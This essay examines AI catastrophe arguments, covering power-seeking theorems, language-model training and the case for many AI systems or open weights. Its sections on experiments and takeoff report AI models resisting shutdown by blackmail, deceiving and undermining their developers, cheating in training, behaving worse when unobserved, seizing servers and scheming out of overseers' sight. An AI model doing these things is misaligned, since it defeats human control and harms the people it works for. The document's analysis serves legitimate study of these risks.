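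Gallow's result depends heavily on how he randomly chooses Sia's desires. He sets the value of each outcome independently, so learning that Sia loves a world with a trillion paperclips gives no reason to think she would like one with two trillion. Few goals a company might give an AI are like this. Someone who asks a system to earn more money or prove more theorems wants more of one thing, and resources usually help produce it. Gallow is right that an AI told to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would only lose time by hoarding resources. His argument is strong against predicting catastrophe merely because an AI's goals are unknown, but much weaker against the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is known and has no limit.

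### From wanting power to taking over the world

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that to support a prediction of disaster, a theorem would have to show that agents with many different goals would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that they would find power useful, or even that they would pursue some of it, is not enough. For example, Thorstad would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

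Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power will not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people. This objection concerns how strongly an agent desires power relative to other things, so the theorem cannot refute it. Turner's definition of power covers any improvement in an agent's ability to get what it wants, so, as Thorstad observes, an AI that tries to put itself in the best position to save the whales is seeking power.

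He also objects to the counting. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had nine states in the earlier example, it would contain nine of the twelve outcomes. The method that favoured staying on in three cases out of four would now favour entering Dreamland just as often. This would imply that developers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe.

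The obvious reply is that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If nine states can be worth no more to the agent than one, the number of states behind each door does not determine what it will do. A paperclip maximiser would certainly stay out of Dreamland, where there are no paperclips, but that follows from its goal, not from the number of states.

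Thorstad's last objection is that the number of possible reward functions that favour resisting shutdown is weak evidence about the goals that training will produce. Suppose that a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to assign the numbers that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. This seems to be the most damaging of Thorstad's criticisms, because the theorem contains no model of training.

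Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied to Gallow and to the earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected value of the final outcome, without assuming that it collects rewards over time or that the world has any particular layout. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals in this more general setting too, but that this may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. Unless we know what an agent wants, we often cannot say which of its options would give it more power. For instance, a fishing fleet helps with some projects for which a printing press is useless, and vice versa.

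Tarsney says the argument for catastrophe requires two more claims. The first is that it is hard to be confident, before an AI is deployed, that training has removed its tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman AI that still has this tendency would be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. The first claim partly answers Thorstad, since people might be unable to rule out a tendency even if they have no reason to think it likely. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the argument deserves, because he thinks it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

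### What training puts into a language model

Thorstad's man was brought up with values that keep him from robbing old ladies. Whether an AI has anything similar depends on how developers make it. In pre-training, a company trains a language model to predict a huge quantity of mostly human writing. In post-training, the company adjusts how the model behaves. Neither stage resembles picking a goal at random from all possible goals.

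*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) gives two reasons to think the classic argument is weaker for language models. First, a system that becomes intelligent by imitating people will tend to pick up roughly human goals along with human reasoning, even if the orthogonality thesis is true in principle. Second, the classic argument implies that better reasoning brings a tendency to maximise, but language models have become excellent reasoners without appearing to maximise anything. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a chatbot consuming the world to count a pile of paperclips again.

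In January 2026, Amodei agreed with much of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described a version of the classic argument that fits modern training better than Bostrom's does. In this version, developers train an AI on many tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs, and gaining power helps with many of them. The AI learns that seeking power works, and then seeks it in the real world too.

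He thinks that people mistake this "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. One of its most important hidden assumptions, in his view, is that an AI pursues one narrow, coherent goal and works out everything else as a means to it. Anthropic's researchers have found that a model instead takes in a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters, or "personas", from the text it reads in pre-training. Post-training seems to strengthen some of these personas more than it gives the model an entirely new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

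Thorstad adds that language models are good at understanding what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up its research, an example he took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It answered that it would not, because the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. Older systems that received their goals as a simple formula had no such understanding.

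This is good evidence that a model can recognise a perverse reading of an instruction. It is weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do during a long task, because a model gives up nothing by answering a question about tumours. Bostrom's machine might also understand that its makers wanted tidy desks and still not care. Understanding and caring may be more closely linked in a language model, which learned how people reason and what they value from the same text, but asking it questions cannot show whether it cares.

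Salib and Goldstein themselves think the reassurance from imitation may not last. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1, are also trained with rewards for long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers in areas like mathematics, where a computer can check them. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies no human had taught it. The more a model's behaviour comes from such rewards rather than imitation, the weaker the reason to expect it to have human goals.

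Companies also build language models into agents, and Amodei observes that models become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. A system with inconsistent aims is unlikely to spend years turning the planet into factories. But customers want AI that can finish a long project without losing track of the project's purpose, so developers have a commercial reason to make it more consistent.

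The critics of the classic argument still think human-like AI could be dangerous. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans have roughly human values and still fight wars over scarce resources. Amodei compares a misaligned AI to the small fraction of people who cause severe harm because of their brains, their experiences or an obsession. He imagines a model that comes to expect that it will rebel because it was trained on science fiction about machines rebelling, one that decides humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals, and one that concludes the world is a video game in which it must defeat all the other players. In each case the AI could kill everyone without wanting an unlimited quantity of anything.

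Salib has also questioned whether an AI would try to make itself more intelligent, one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. An AI that built a more capable successor could not be sure that the successor would share its goals, and so would face the same alignment problem that people face now. The theory also holds that an AI would try to preserve its goals, which would give it a reason to avoid improving itself. The objection no longer holds if the AI finds a reliable way to pass its goals on.

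### What experiments on single models have shown

Several experiments have shown that training can produce a goal the developers did not intend. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Researchers trained another system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red block, but it stood the red block on its end and let it fall. In both cases the designers rewarded the wrong thing, as in Bostrom's story.

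An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is closer to Yudkowsky's version of the story. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and in new surroundings it kept chopping as fast as it could until it had destroyed the forest. Thorstad replies that many such examples rely on very simple systems, and that none shows an error nearly severe enough to lead an AI to disempower humanity. Unlike these agents, a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

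Amodei reports stranger behaviour in tests of large language models. In one experiment, when researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Leading models from all the other major developers often did the same when Anthropic tested them. These tests show that the behaviour occurs, but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

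The blackmail looks like instrumental convergence, since staying on helps a model finish any task. But a model might also resort to blackmail because it is continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a threatened machine fights back. Amodei thinks that power-seeking could come from a persona instead of from reasoning about means and ends. If the model is reasoning about how to protect a goal, a stronger goal should make it resist harder, and rewording the scenario should have little effect. Rewording should have a large effect if the model is playing a part.

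The researchers told the model about the shutdown, so an experiment of this kind shows how a model behaves in a situation it is given. It can show that a model will take drastic steps to protect itself or its task, which supports the premise about instrumental goals. But the paperclip argument also assumes that training has given the model an open-ended final goal, and the experiment cannot show that. A goal from training could persist in every copy of the model and in situations that nobody thought to test, while an aim from an instruction may disappear when the conversation ends.

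In two other experiments that Amodei describes, researchers changed the training itself. In one, they gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived and undermined the company's employees when they gave it instructions, because it believed it should work against evil people. In the other, they trained Claude in environments where it could cheat, and told it not to. It cheated, concluded that it must be a "bad person", and then behaved destructively in other ways.

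Anthropic solved the second problem by changing the instructions. It now tells the model to cheat whenever it can, because this helps the company understand its training environments. The model still cheats, but no longer concludes from this that it is bad. Both the problem and the solution would have been very hard to predict from a theory about ideal agents and their goals. The episode supports Amodei's claim that training can go wrong in ways nobody expects, and shows that developers can repair some of the faults they find.

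Critics object that such experiments put the model in unrealistic situations where bad behaviour is the logical response. Amodei answers that ordinary training may create similar situations, which developers will recognise only afterwards. He adds that the cheating experiment used real production training environments. His reply is reasonable for that experiment, but less so for the one with the invented employees. OpenAI's agents took control of real servers in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which was not an invented scenario.

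Good behaviour in a test is also difficult to interpret. During some of Anthropic's pre-release checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. In 2025, Anthropic researchers altered a test model's internals so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it became more misaligned. Developers therefore have to ask whether a model that behaves well in a test would do the same if it thought nobody was watching. The same doubt applies to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o.

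### Why a weaker tendency still matters

Amodei rejects the argument from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable. He expects some of the odd behaviour that emerges in training to be coherent and persistent, and some of it to be destructive, which becomes dangerous as models grow more capable. He heads a company that sells AI and advertises its concern for safety, so he has an interest in the danger being seen as real but manageable. Still, his position fits the evidence better than a confident prediction of either doom or safety. On his view, the risk of misalignment depends on how a developer trains and checks a model.

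The number of developers matters more on this view than on the classic one. If almost every superintelligence would try to seize the world, restricting the technology to one careful company would do little except delay a catastrophe, because that company's system would probably be fatal too. If only a few attempts would turn out badly, each separately trained system adds another chance of a bad result, and a careless developer adds more risk than a careful one. A thousand copies of one model do not add a thousand independent chances, because they share the effects of the same training. But someone who downloads a model and trains it further may change its character without running any of the original developer's tests.

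Supporters of wide access can draw on Tarsney's last result. He argues that instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever an AI wanted, it would do at least as well with the power to bring about any outcome as without it, unless it objected to the means of getting that power. An AI surrounded by strong rivals cannot gain such power, so its choices depend much more on the details of its goals.

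## The case that many AI systems prevent a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone brings down the whole system, such as the only generator in a hospital. Engineers deal with it by adding a second generator. Many supporters of wide access to AI propose a similar remedy for the paperclip maximiser. They argue that if one powerful AI goes wrong, other powerful AIs should be around to stop it.

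### OpenAI's reasoning in 2015

On 11 December, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company. Its founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same sentence from OpenAI's website with a different ending, "as is possible safely". The word "safely" would have let the founders later withhold a dangerous model without breaking their promise. They also said they would encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world, but they did not promise to provide computing power to others.

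Elon Musk and Sam Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy that month, in an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a "Dr. Evil" who used its work. Musk said the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that most humans are good and can collectively contain the bad ones, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

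Musk's answer was mainly about misuse. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* quotes him telling Levy that the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no person or small group could have an "AI superpower". Altman's answer also covers an AI that fails without anyone intending it, so it is a more direct reply to the paperclip story.

Altman's comparison with human society works partly because people have roughly similar strength. No criminal is a thousand times stronger than a police officer, and even the most capable criminal needs sleep. AI systems may not be so evenly matched. Altman also compared only two extremes, a great many AIs and one AI far more powerful than the rest. A few systems of similar strength, each under close control, would also keep one another in check, so the danger of a single dominant AI does not by itself justify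 giving everyone the code.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended open release in an interview with TIME in January 2024. He wanted developers to open up the technology as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He argued that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, on purpose or by mistake, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, as police and armies deal with human threats.

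The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, and that nobody would have such a monopoly in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger than AI to people in North America.

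This does not answer the objection. American police can cope with an armed population because they have far more people and equipment than any gunman. LeCun's comparison therefore works only if the good side is stronger, and he did say that the good AIs would be smarter. But if a company publishes its best model, bad actors can download it on the same day as everybody else, so the good side's advantage would have to come from something other than the model.

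Meta, LeCun's employer, made a similar case for openness. In a July 2024 letter quoted by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". He expected it to spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. A year later he was more cautious about what Meta should release. Meta has since released both open and closed models. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the larger Muse Spark was proprietary when Muse Glimmer came out. On 15 October 2026, the company published the weights of a much larger model, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as built for coding and agentic work.

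Zuckerberg's letter of August 2026, published by Meta, explains why defenders would have the advantage, which LeCun's answer did not. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more computing power, so they can get "significantly more intelligence from the same models", and that in some cases they will have more advanced models too. He also proposes that frontier laboratories give the government access to new models during training, so that engineers can find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the models are released to the public.

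Musk wanted nobody to have a superpower, while Zuckerberg wants the people who protect society to have more power than those who threaten it. Zuckerberg's version is more realistic about how societies keep order, but it makes safety depend on who has the advantage and whether they keep control of their own systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the letter appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

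### What the argument assumes

Bostrom set out the argument in 2017 in order to criticise it. If many AIs had similar capabilities, he wrote, one whose controls failed might do less damage, because other AIs, "presumably under human control", would be there "to hem it in". The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. No AI system is far ahead of all the others.
2. When one system goes wrong, most of the others stay under human control.
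3. The others do not share the flaw that made it go wrong.
4. The others can detect it and resist it in time.
5. Wide access to AI produces a world in which all this is true.
6. Therefore wide access lowers the risk that the failure of one system destroys humanity.

If one AI system is far ahead, the others may fail to stop it even if they are loyal to people and watch for threats. Having many systems also doesn't protect people if the others share its flaw or prefer to cooperate with it. Even if a balance among AI systems would keep people safe, wide access might be a poor way to create one.

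Bostrom suggests that a single developer might be better at building several AIs that keep one another in balance. It could match their capabilities deliberately, while competing developers would end up with whatever balance the competition produced. The single developer's AIs would probably be more alike, and so more likely to fail together. But open development also tends to make systems alike, because laboratories can reuse the same code and algorithms. Bostrom therefore considers the effect of openness on the diversity of AI systems ambiguous.

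He describes one advantage of separate developers while looking for assumptions that would make the argument work. If a developer gave one of its AIs a goal different from its own, that AI would no longer work purely in the developer's interest, so each developer would tend to give all its AIs the same goal. Different developers would choose different goals without anyone asking them to. This helps only if a difference in goals is enough to make AIs built on the same design check one another.

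### How a lead becomes decisive

If no AI is far ahead, none can have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage has to hold against armies, governments and every other AI, so the owner of the best model must also be able to turn its ability into power over the physical world before rivals catch up or join forces.

Slate Star Codex points out that when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it destroyed two cities but otherwise mostly failed to press its advantage, and that Soviet spies stole the designs. A lead can therefore be lost, and people who have one may not use it to conquer everyone else. A paperclip maximiser would have fewer reasons to hold back, since it would not answer to voters or care about the people it attacked. If it had such a lead, we could only hope that it lost the lead before it could conquer us.

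How long a lead would need to last depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the rise of AI from below human ability to far above it. *Should AI Be Open?* describes a slow takeoff in which many roughly equal AIs develop together and people have time to adjust them. OpenAI's original plan to give everyone an AI makes most sense then. In the essay's example of a "hard takeoff", an AI is about as intelligent as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has solved a famous mathematical problem and begun to build a ring around the sun. The plan would be little help in that case, because events would soon move too fast for anybody to direct an AI.

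The faster AI improves, the more a head start matters. Suppose the second-best laboratory is always six months behind the leader. If the capability of AI doubles every year, the leader's system is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. Capability has no agreed unit, and a 64-fold advantage on some test might matter much less in a war, but a six-month lead that is harmless when progress is slow can be decisive when it is fast.

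A fast takeoff also leaves less time to notice that something is wrong. Platformer refers to 2026 revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company on secret message boards for months. If capability doubled every month, a system that went unnoticed for three months would be eight times as capable by the time anyone tried to stop it.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

In the arithmetic above, the leader's head start stays at six months. But the leader could use its AI to do AI research, and its better AI might then help it to improve faster than the followers. Let C be the capability of a laboratory's AI, and suppose that C grows at the rate

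growth of C per year = C^a.

The exponent a measures how much a more capable AI helps with the next improvement, after allowing for the possibility that the remaining problems are harder. For example, a leading laboratory might start with C = 2 and a follower with C = 1.

If a is 1/2, the follower gradually closes the gap in relative terms, and after ten years the leader is only 14% ahead. If a is 1, the leader stays twice as capable. If a is 2, the leader's capability grows without limit within six months, while the follower's only doubles. Shortages of chips and electricity would limit any real laboratory's growth, but when the feedback is strong, a modest lead can still become decisive before the follower has made much progress.

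People disagree about which case resembles reality. *Should AI Be Open?* supports the idea of a hard takeoff by comparing AI progress to evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears. Humans then needed only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On this view, a small step in intelligence can make an enormous difference to what a species can do. The comparison is weaker evidence about speed, because human brains changed little in that time. People developed nuclear weapons by accumulating knowledge over many generations, much of it by sharing what they learned.

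LeCun argued in a speech at UN Open Source Week in 2026 that AI will advance more slowly (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He says that language models can invent new things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can automatically check whether a new program or theorem is correct. He thinks AI can hardly improve itself outside those fields. He expects another revolution in AI before machines can deal well with the physical world, and does not expect human-level intelligence within two or three years.

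If LeCun is right, no company can suddenly turn a lead in language models into general superiority, and rivals will have years to catch up. But he makes an exception for programming and mathematics, the two fields AI research most depends on. Researchers write programs, work out the mathematics of training and run experiments that a computer can often score. An AI that couldn't do housework could therefore still speed up AI research a great deal.

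LeCun's strongest reply would be that faster research on language models still won't give them an understanding of the physical world. This is plausible if they lack an idea that today's models can't help find, but much less so if they can. He offered no measurements in the speech, and he has a stake in the question because he founded a company on the hypothesis that AI needs a revolution.

The balance between laboratories depends on whether major advances are arriving faster and whether the leader is pulling away. The amount of code that AI writes inside a laboratory also would not settle this. A company may write ten times as much code and make discoveries only slightly faster, because its researchers still have to test their ideas on the same number of chips. If every laboratory had equally good AI researchers, progress could speed up enormously without giving any of them a larger lead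 in time, though by the arithmetic above, even a constant delay would then become more dangerous.

### Whether openness keeps the leaders close together

Publishing a model narrows the gap between the leader and its followers, who can use the model in their own research. The effect depends on what the leader publishes and when. A company that uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it gets six months of help that nobody else has. Zuckerberg's proposal to share unfinished models with the government would reduce the company's head start over the government, but not over anyone else.

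Bostrom argued that openness does more to equalise developers when they also publish their algorithms and code. Differences in computing power and data then become the main reasons one developer is ahead of another. He thought a single company or small group was more likely to get far ahead through a secret algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computers. Sharing breakthroughs would close off the likelier route, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's original plan.

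Open development could have the opposite effect if the world already had enough computing power for a superintelligence and lacked only one final idea, a situation researchers call a hardware overhang. When development is closed, each group has to make all the discoveries itself, so a group ten times as large has more than ten times the chance of finishing first. When development is open, everyone shares the earlier discoveries and the winner is whoever adds the last one, so a group's chance is roughly proportional to its size.

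Suppose one group of 1,000 researchers and a hundred groups of ten are racing to build the first superintelligence. If a group's chance of winning under closed development is proportional to the square of its size, the large group wins about 99% of the time. If the chance under open development is proportional to size, the large group wins only half the time, and a team of ten wins the other half. Openness makes the groups' chances more equal, but the race can still have a single winner. If the takeoff is also fast, that winner may be a very small group with nobody strong enough to check it.

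### Equal weights and unequal computing power

Suppose developers share everything and everyone has the same model. One actor has enough computers to run a million copies at once, and a thousand others can run a hundred each, or 100,000 in total. The large actor can therefore run ten times as many copies as all the others combined, and ten thousand times as many as any one of them, even though they all have the same weights.

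Extra copies are especially useful for tasks that call for many attempts. Suppose some important software has a hidden flaw, and each copy makes one independent attempt a day to find it, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. On a given day, a small actor has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the thousand small actors finds it, and a 99.995% chance that the large actor does. If the large actor is hostile, the others can protect themselves only if one of them finds the flaw, tells the rest, and gets the software repaired before the attack.

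On other tasks, copies interfere with one another. If a group's output grew only with the square root of its size, the large actor would produce 1,000 times as much as a single copy. Each small actor would produce ten times as much as a single copy, so the thousand of them would produce 10,000 times as much in total. This would help them only if their efforts added up, and a thousand owners working separately would probably repeat much of one another's work.

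The example supports Zuckerberg's argument if the large actor is a trustworthy defender and the danger comes from one of the small actors, because the defender would then have an advantage of ten thousand to one. However, a rogue AI could reduce that advantage by capturing other people's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The thousand small actors offer much less protection if the large actor's own system goes wrong. A second actor with a million copies could oppose it with ten times as many copies as all the small actors combined. If there were ten such large actors and one's system failed, the other nine would have nine million copies to oppose its one million, and the small actors would add only 100,000. The case for a balance of power is therefore mainly a case for several independent holders of large computing capacity. Giving everyone the weights may be worthwhile for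 other reasons, but it adds little to this balance.

Most people could not run even a hundred copies of a large AI model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that two linked Apple Mac Studio computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, can run it. If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights need 816 gigabytes, too much for one machine. A hundred copies would therefore take two hundred machines, and a million copies would take two million. Data centres use their hardware more efficiently because one set of weights can serve many users at once, which gives their owners a further advantage.

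People who lack the computers to run an open model can rent access from one of several hosting companies, but the owners of the computers set the terms. CSET pointed out in its overview of open models, written after a US executive order of October 2023, that many actors may lack the computing power to use, adjust or experiment with them at scale. It also thought that open models could make people less dependent on a handful of rich companies. Both can be true, because a small firm may need little computing power to run its business, while resisting a hostile AI would take far more than it could afford.

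Meta's own plan would not give everyone equal computing power, which Zuckerberg accepts will always be finite. He promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more, which he expects to direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But bids depend on wealth as well as need, so a rich company could outbid a million poor users who were trying to protect themselves.

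Bostrom argued that once everyone has the algorithms, influence over the future depends on computing power, and therefore on existing wealth and political power, rather than on which laboratory happens to make a discovery. Some people might prefer this, particularly since governments can exercise some control over hardware. In 2017 he judged computing power to be "fairly widely distributed", including between countries. The balance that wide access is supposed to create depends on whether computing power remains widely distributed among its largest holders.

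Smaller actors could also pool their resources. LeCun is promoting Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would train a shared model on their own computers and exchange its parameters without handing over their data. The project held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from countries including India, Japan and Vietnam. If it succeeds, its members could have a model that none of them could have trained alone. They would still need their own computing power to run many copies of it. Because they would all start from the same model, they could also all inherit the same flaw.

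## How the risk changes with the number of systems and actors

How much a shared flaw matters depends on how many systems must fail to cause a catastrophe. People who expect AI systems to check one another assume that most would have to fail together, while people who worry about every additional system assume that one failure would be enough. The two groups can therefore disagree about whether ten AI systems are safer than one even if neither makes a mistake in its calculations.

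### Ten systems instead of one

Suppose that each of N systems has a probability p of failing in some period, where failing means turning against the people responsible for it. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so one system's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. If a catastrophe happens only when every system fails, its probability is

p^N.

If one failure is enough, people are safe only when all N systems work, and the probability of a catastrophe is

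1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p = 0.1, a single system brings a risk of 0.1 under either formula. With ten systems (N = 10), the risk falls to 10^-10, or one in ten billion, if extinction requires all of them to fail, but rises to about 0.65 if one failure is enough. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the risk from any real AI.

In engineering, a parallel system works as long as one of its components does. *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, describes a more general arrangement, which works as long as at least a certain number of its components do. A balance of power among AI systems is probably closer to this general case, since one loyal system is unlikely to hold off nine hostile ones. If a catastrophe requires at least six of the ten systems to fail, so that the hostile ones outnumber the loyal ones, its probability is about 0.00015. Supporters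 of a balance of power therefore don't need to assume that one loyal system could save everyone.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, makes the opposite assumption, that any one firm could make a catastrophic error, so the odds rise with the number of firms. On that assumption, keeping the total risk below 1% would require a failure probability of about one in 1,000 or less for each of ten independent systems, or about one in 100,000 or less for each of a thousand.

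### A flaw that every system shares

AI systems built from the same code or trained on the same data are unlikely to fail independently. When several components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A flood that disables both generators in a hospital's basement is an example. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat the purpose of spare components.

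Suppose the ten AI systems have a 0.05 probability of sharing a flaw that makes them all fail, and each system also has a probability of about 0.053 of failing because of its own separate flaw. A system works only if it has neither flaw, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.947, or 0.9. Each system's total risk of failure is therefore still 0.1, but the systems' failures are now linked.

| A catastrophe happens if | Separate flaws only | Shared and separate flaws | Shared flaw only |
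|---|---|---|---|
| all ten systems fail | 0.0000000001 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| at least six fail | 0.00015 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| any one fails | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

In every column, one system in ten fails on average. When the systems have separate flaws, at least one usually fails, but all ten almost never do. A shared flaw makes it far more likely that all ten fail at once, which is worse if we rely on the other systems to stop one that fails. It also makes it more likely that none fails, which is better if a single failure would be fatal. In the last column, the systems either all fail or all work, so having ten is the same as having one.

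A shared flaw also limits how much adding systems can reduce the risk. If a catastrophe requires all the systems to fail, adding a second one reduces the risk from 0.1 to about 0.053, and adding eight more barely reduces it further. If one failure is enough, the risk keeps growing as systems are added, and with a hundred systems it exceeds 0.99 despite the shared flaw. Diversity among a few systems therefore helps a balance of power more than a large number of systems does. Experiments are needed to find out how many flaws real AI models share.

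Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to the safeguards on a single AI. Suppose a developer uses ten safety techniques, each with a one in ten chance of failing, and any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. The risk of disaster is one in ten billion if the techniques fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. One such condition is that a developer is unwilling to accept the "safety tax", meaning whatever must be given up, such as performance, to make a system safe. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often techniques fail together.

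Both formulas can apply at once. Suppose ten developers each use three independent safeguards, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, and a developer's AI goes wrong only if all three fail. Each developer has a risk of 0.001, and the risk that at least one AI goes wrong is about 0.01. If each developer's three safeguards always fail together, the risk goes back up to 0.65. Even someone who believes that one rogue AI would be enough to kill everyone could accept several developers if their safeguards were good and failed for different reasons.

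### When the most optimistic actor decides

People can also be wrong about whether an AI is safe to build or release. This mistake resembles the "winner's curse" that economists have studied in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest bidder wins, so the winner has often overestimated its value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the curse as the possibility that the winner has paid too much.

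*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that the risk of a harmful action can rise with the number of people able to take it, even when all of them are trying to do good. If each person can act alone, whether the action is taken depends on the person who judges it most favourably. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not, but one person was enough to start the plague that followed.

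In their model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose V is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then has about a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. The formula is the same as for AI systems when one failure is enough, except that p is now the chance of misjudgement.

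Nobody in this model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average. But the highest estimate determines what happens, and the highest of many estimates tends to be further from the truth than the highest of a few. The problem would therefore remain even if every laboratory had good intentions and competent staff.

Ten laboratories might each have a model that would do more harm than good if anyone could download it. If nine keep theirs private but the tenth overestimates the benefits and publishes its model, the other nine can do little about it, because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse, and say that it also affects reversible actions, but less severely.

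Developers judge such releases differently. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the French company Mistral AI presents its open models as a way for France to gain independence in AI, and Meta had long been the most ideologically committed to openness among the major American developers. OpenAI delayed an open model over safety concerns. The model of the curse leaves out motives such as commerce and national strategy, which may push developers towards release more strongly than honest error does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that even for models not capable enough to be dangerous, whether the benefits of openness outweigh the added risk depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. So even if they all agree about the facts, the one most tolerant of risk can still release a model.

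Several organisations already have models of similar ability. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, and on practical biological knowledge it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, so OpenAI could not have kept this level of ability private by itself. The scores don't show that any of these models was dangerous.

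This also makes each later release matter less. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that keeping a model private delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A state agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small team defending a hospital's network might have to wait. The tenth laboratory to publish may therefore be right that its release adds little harm. But every laboratory can also justify publishing by expecting another to publish soon, and if they all reason this way, their expectations cause the release.

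### Votes, vetoes and the record of mavericks

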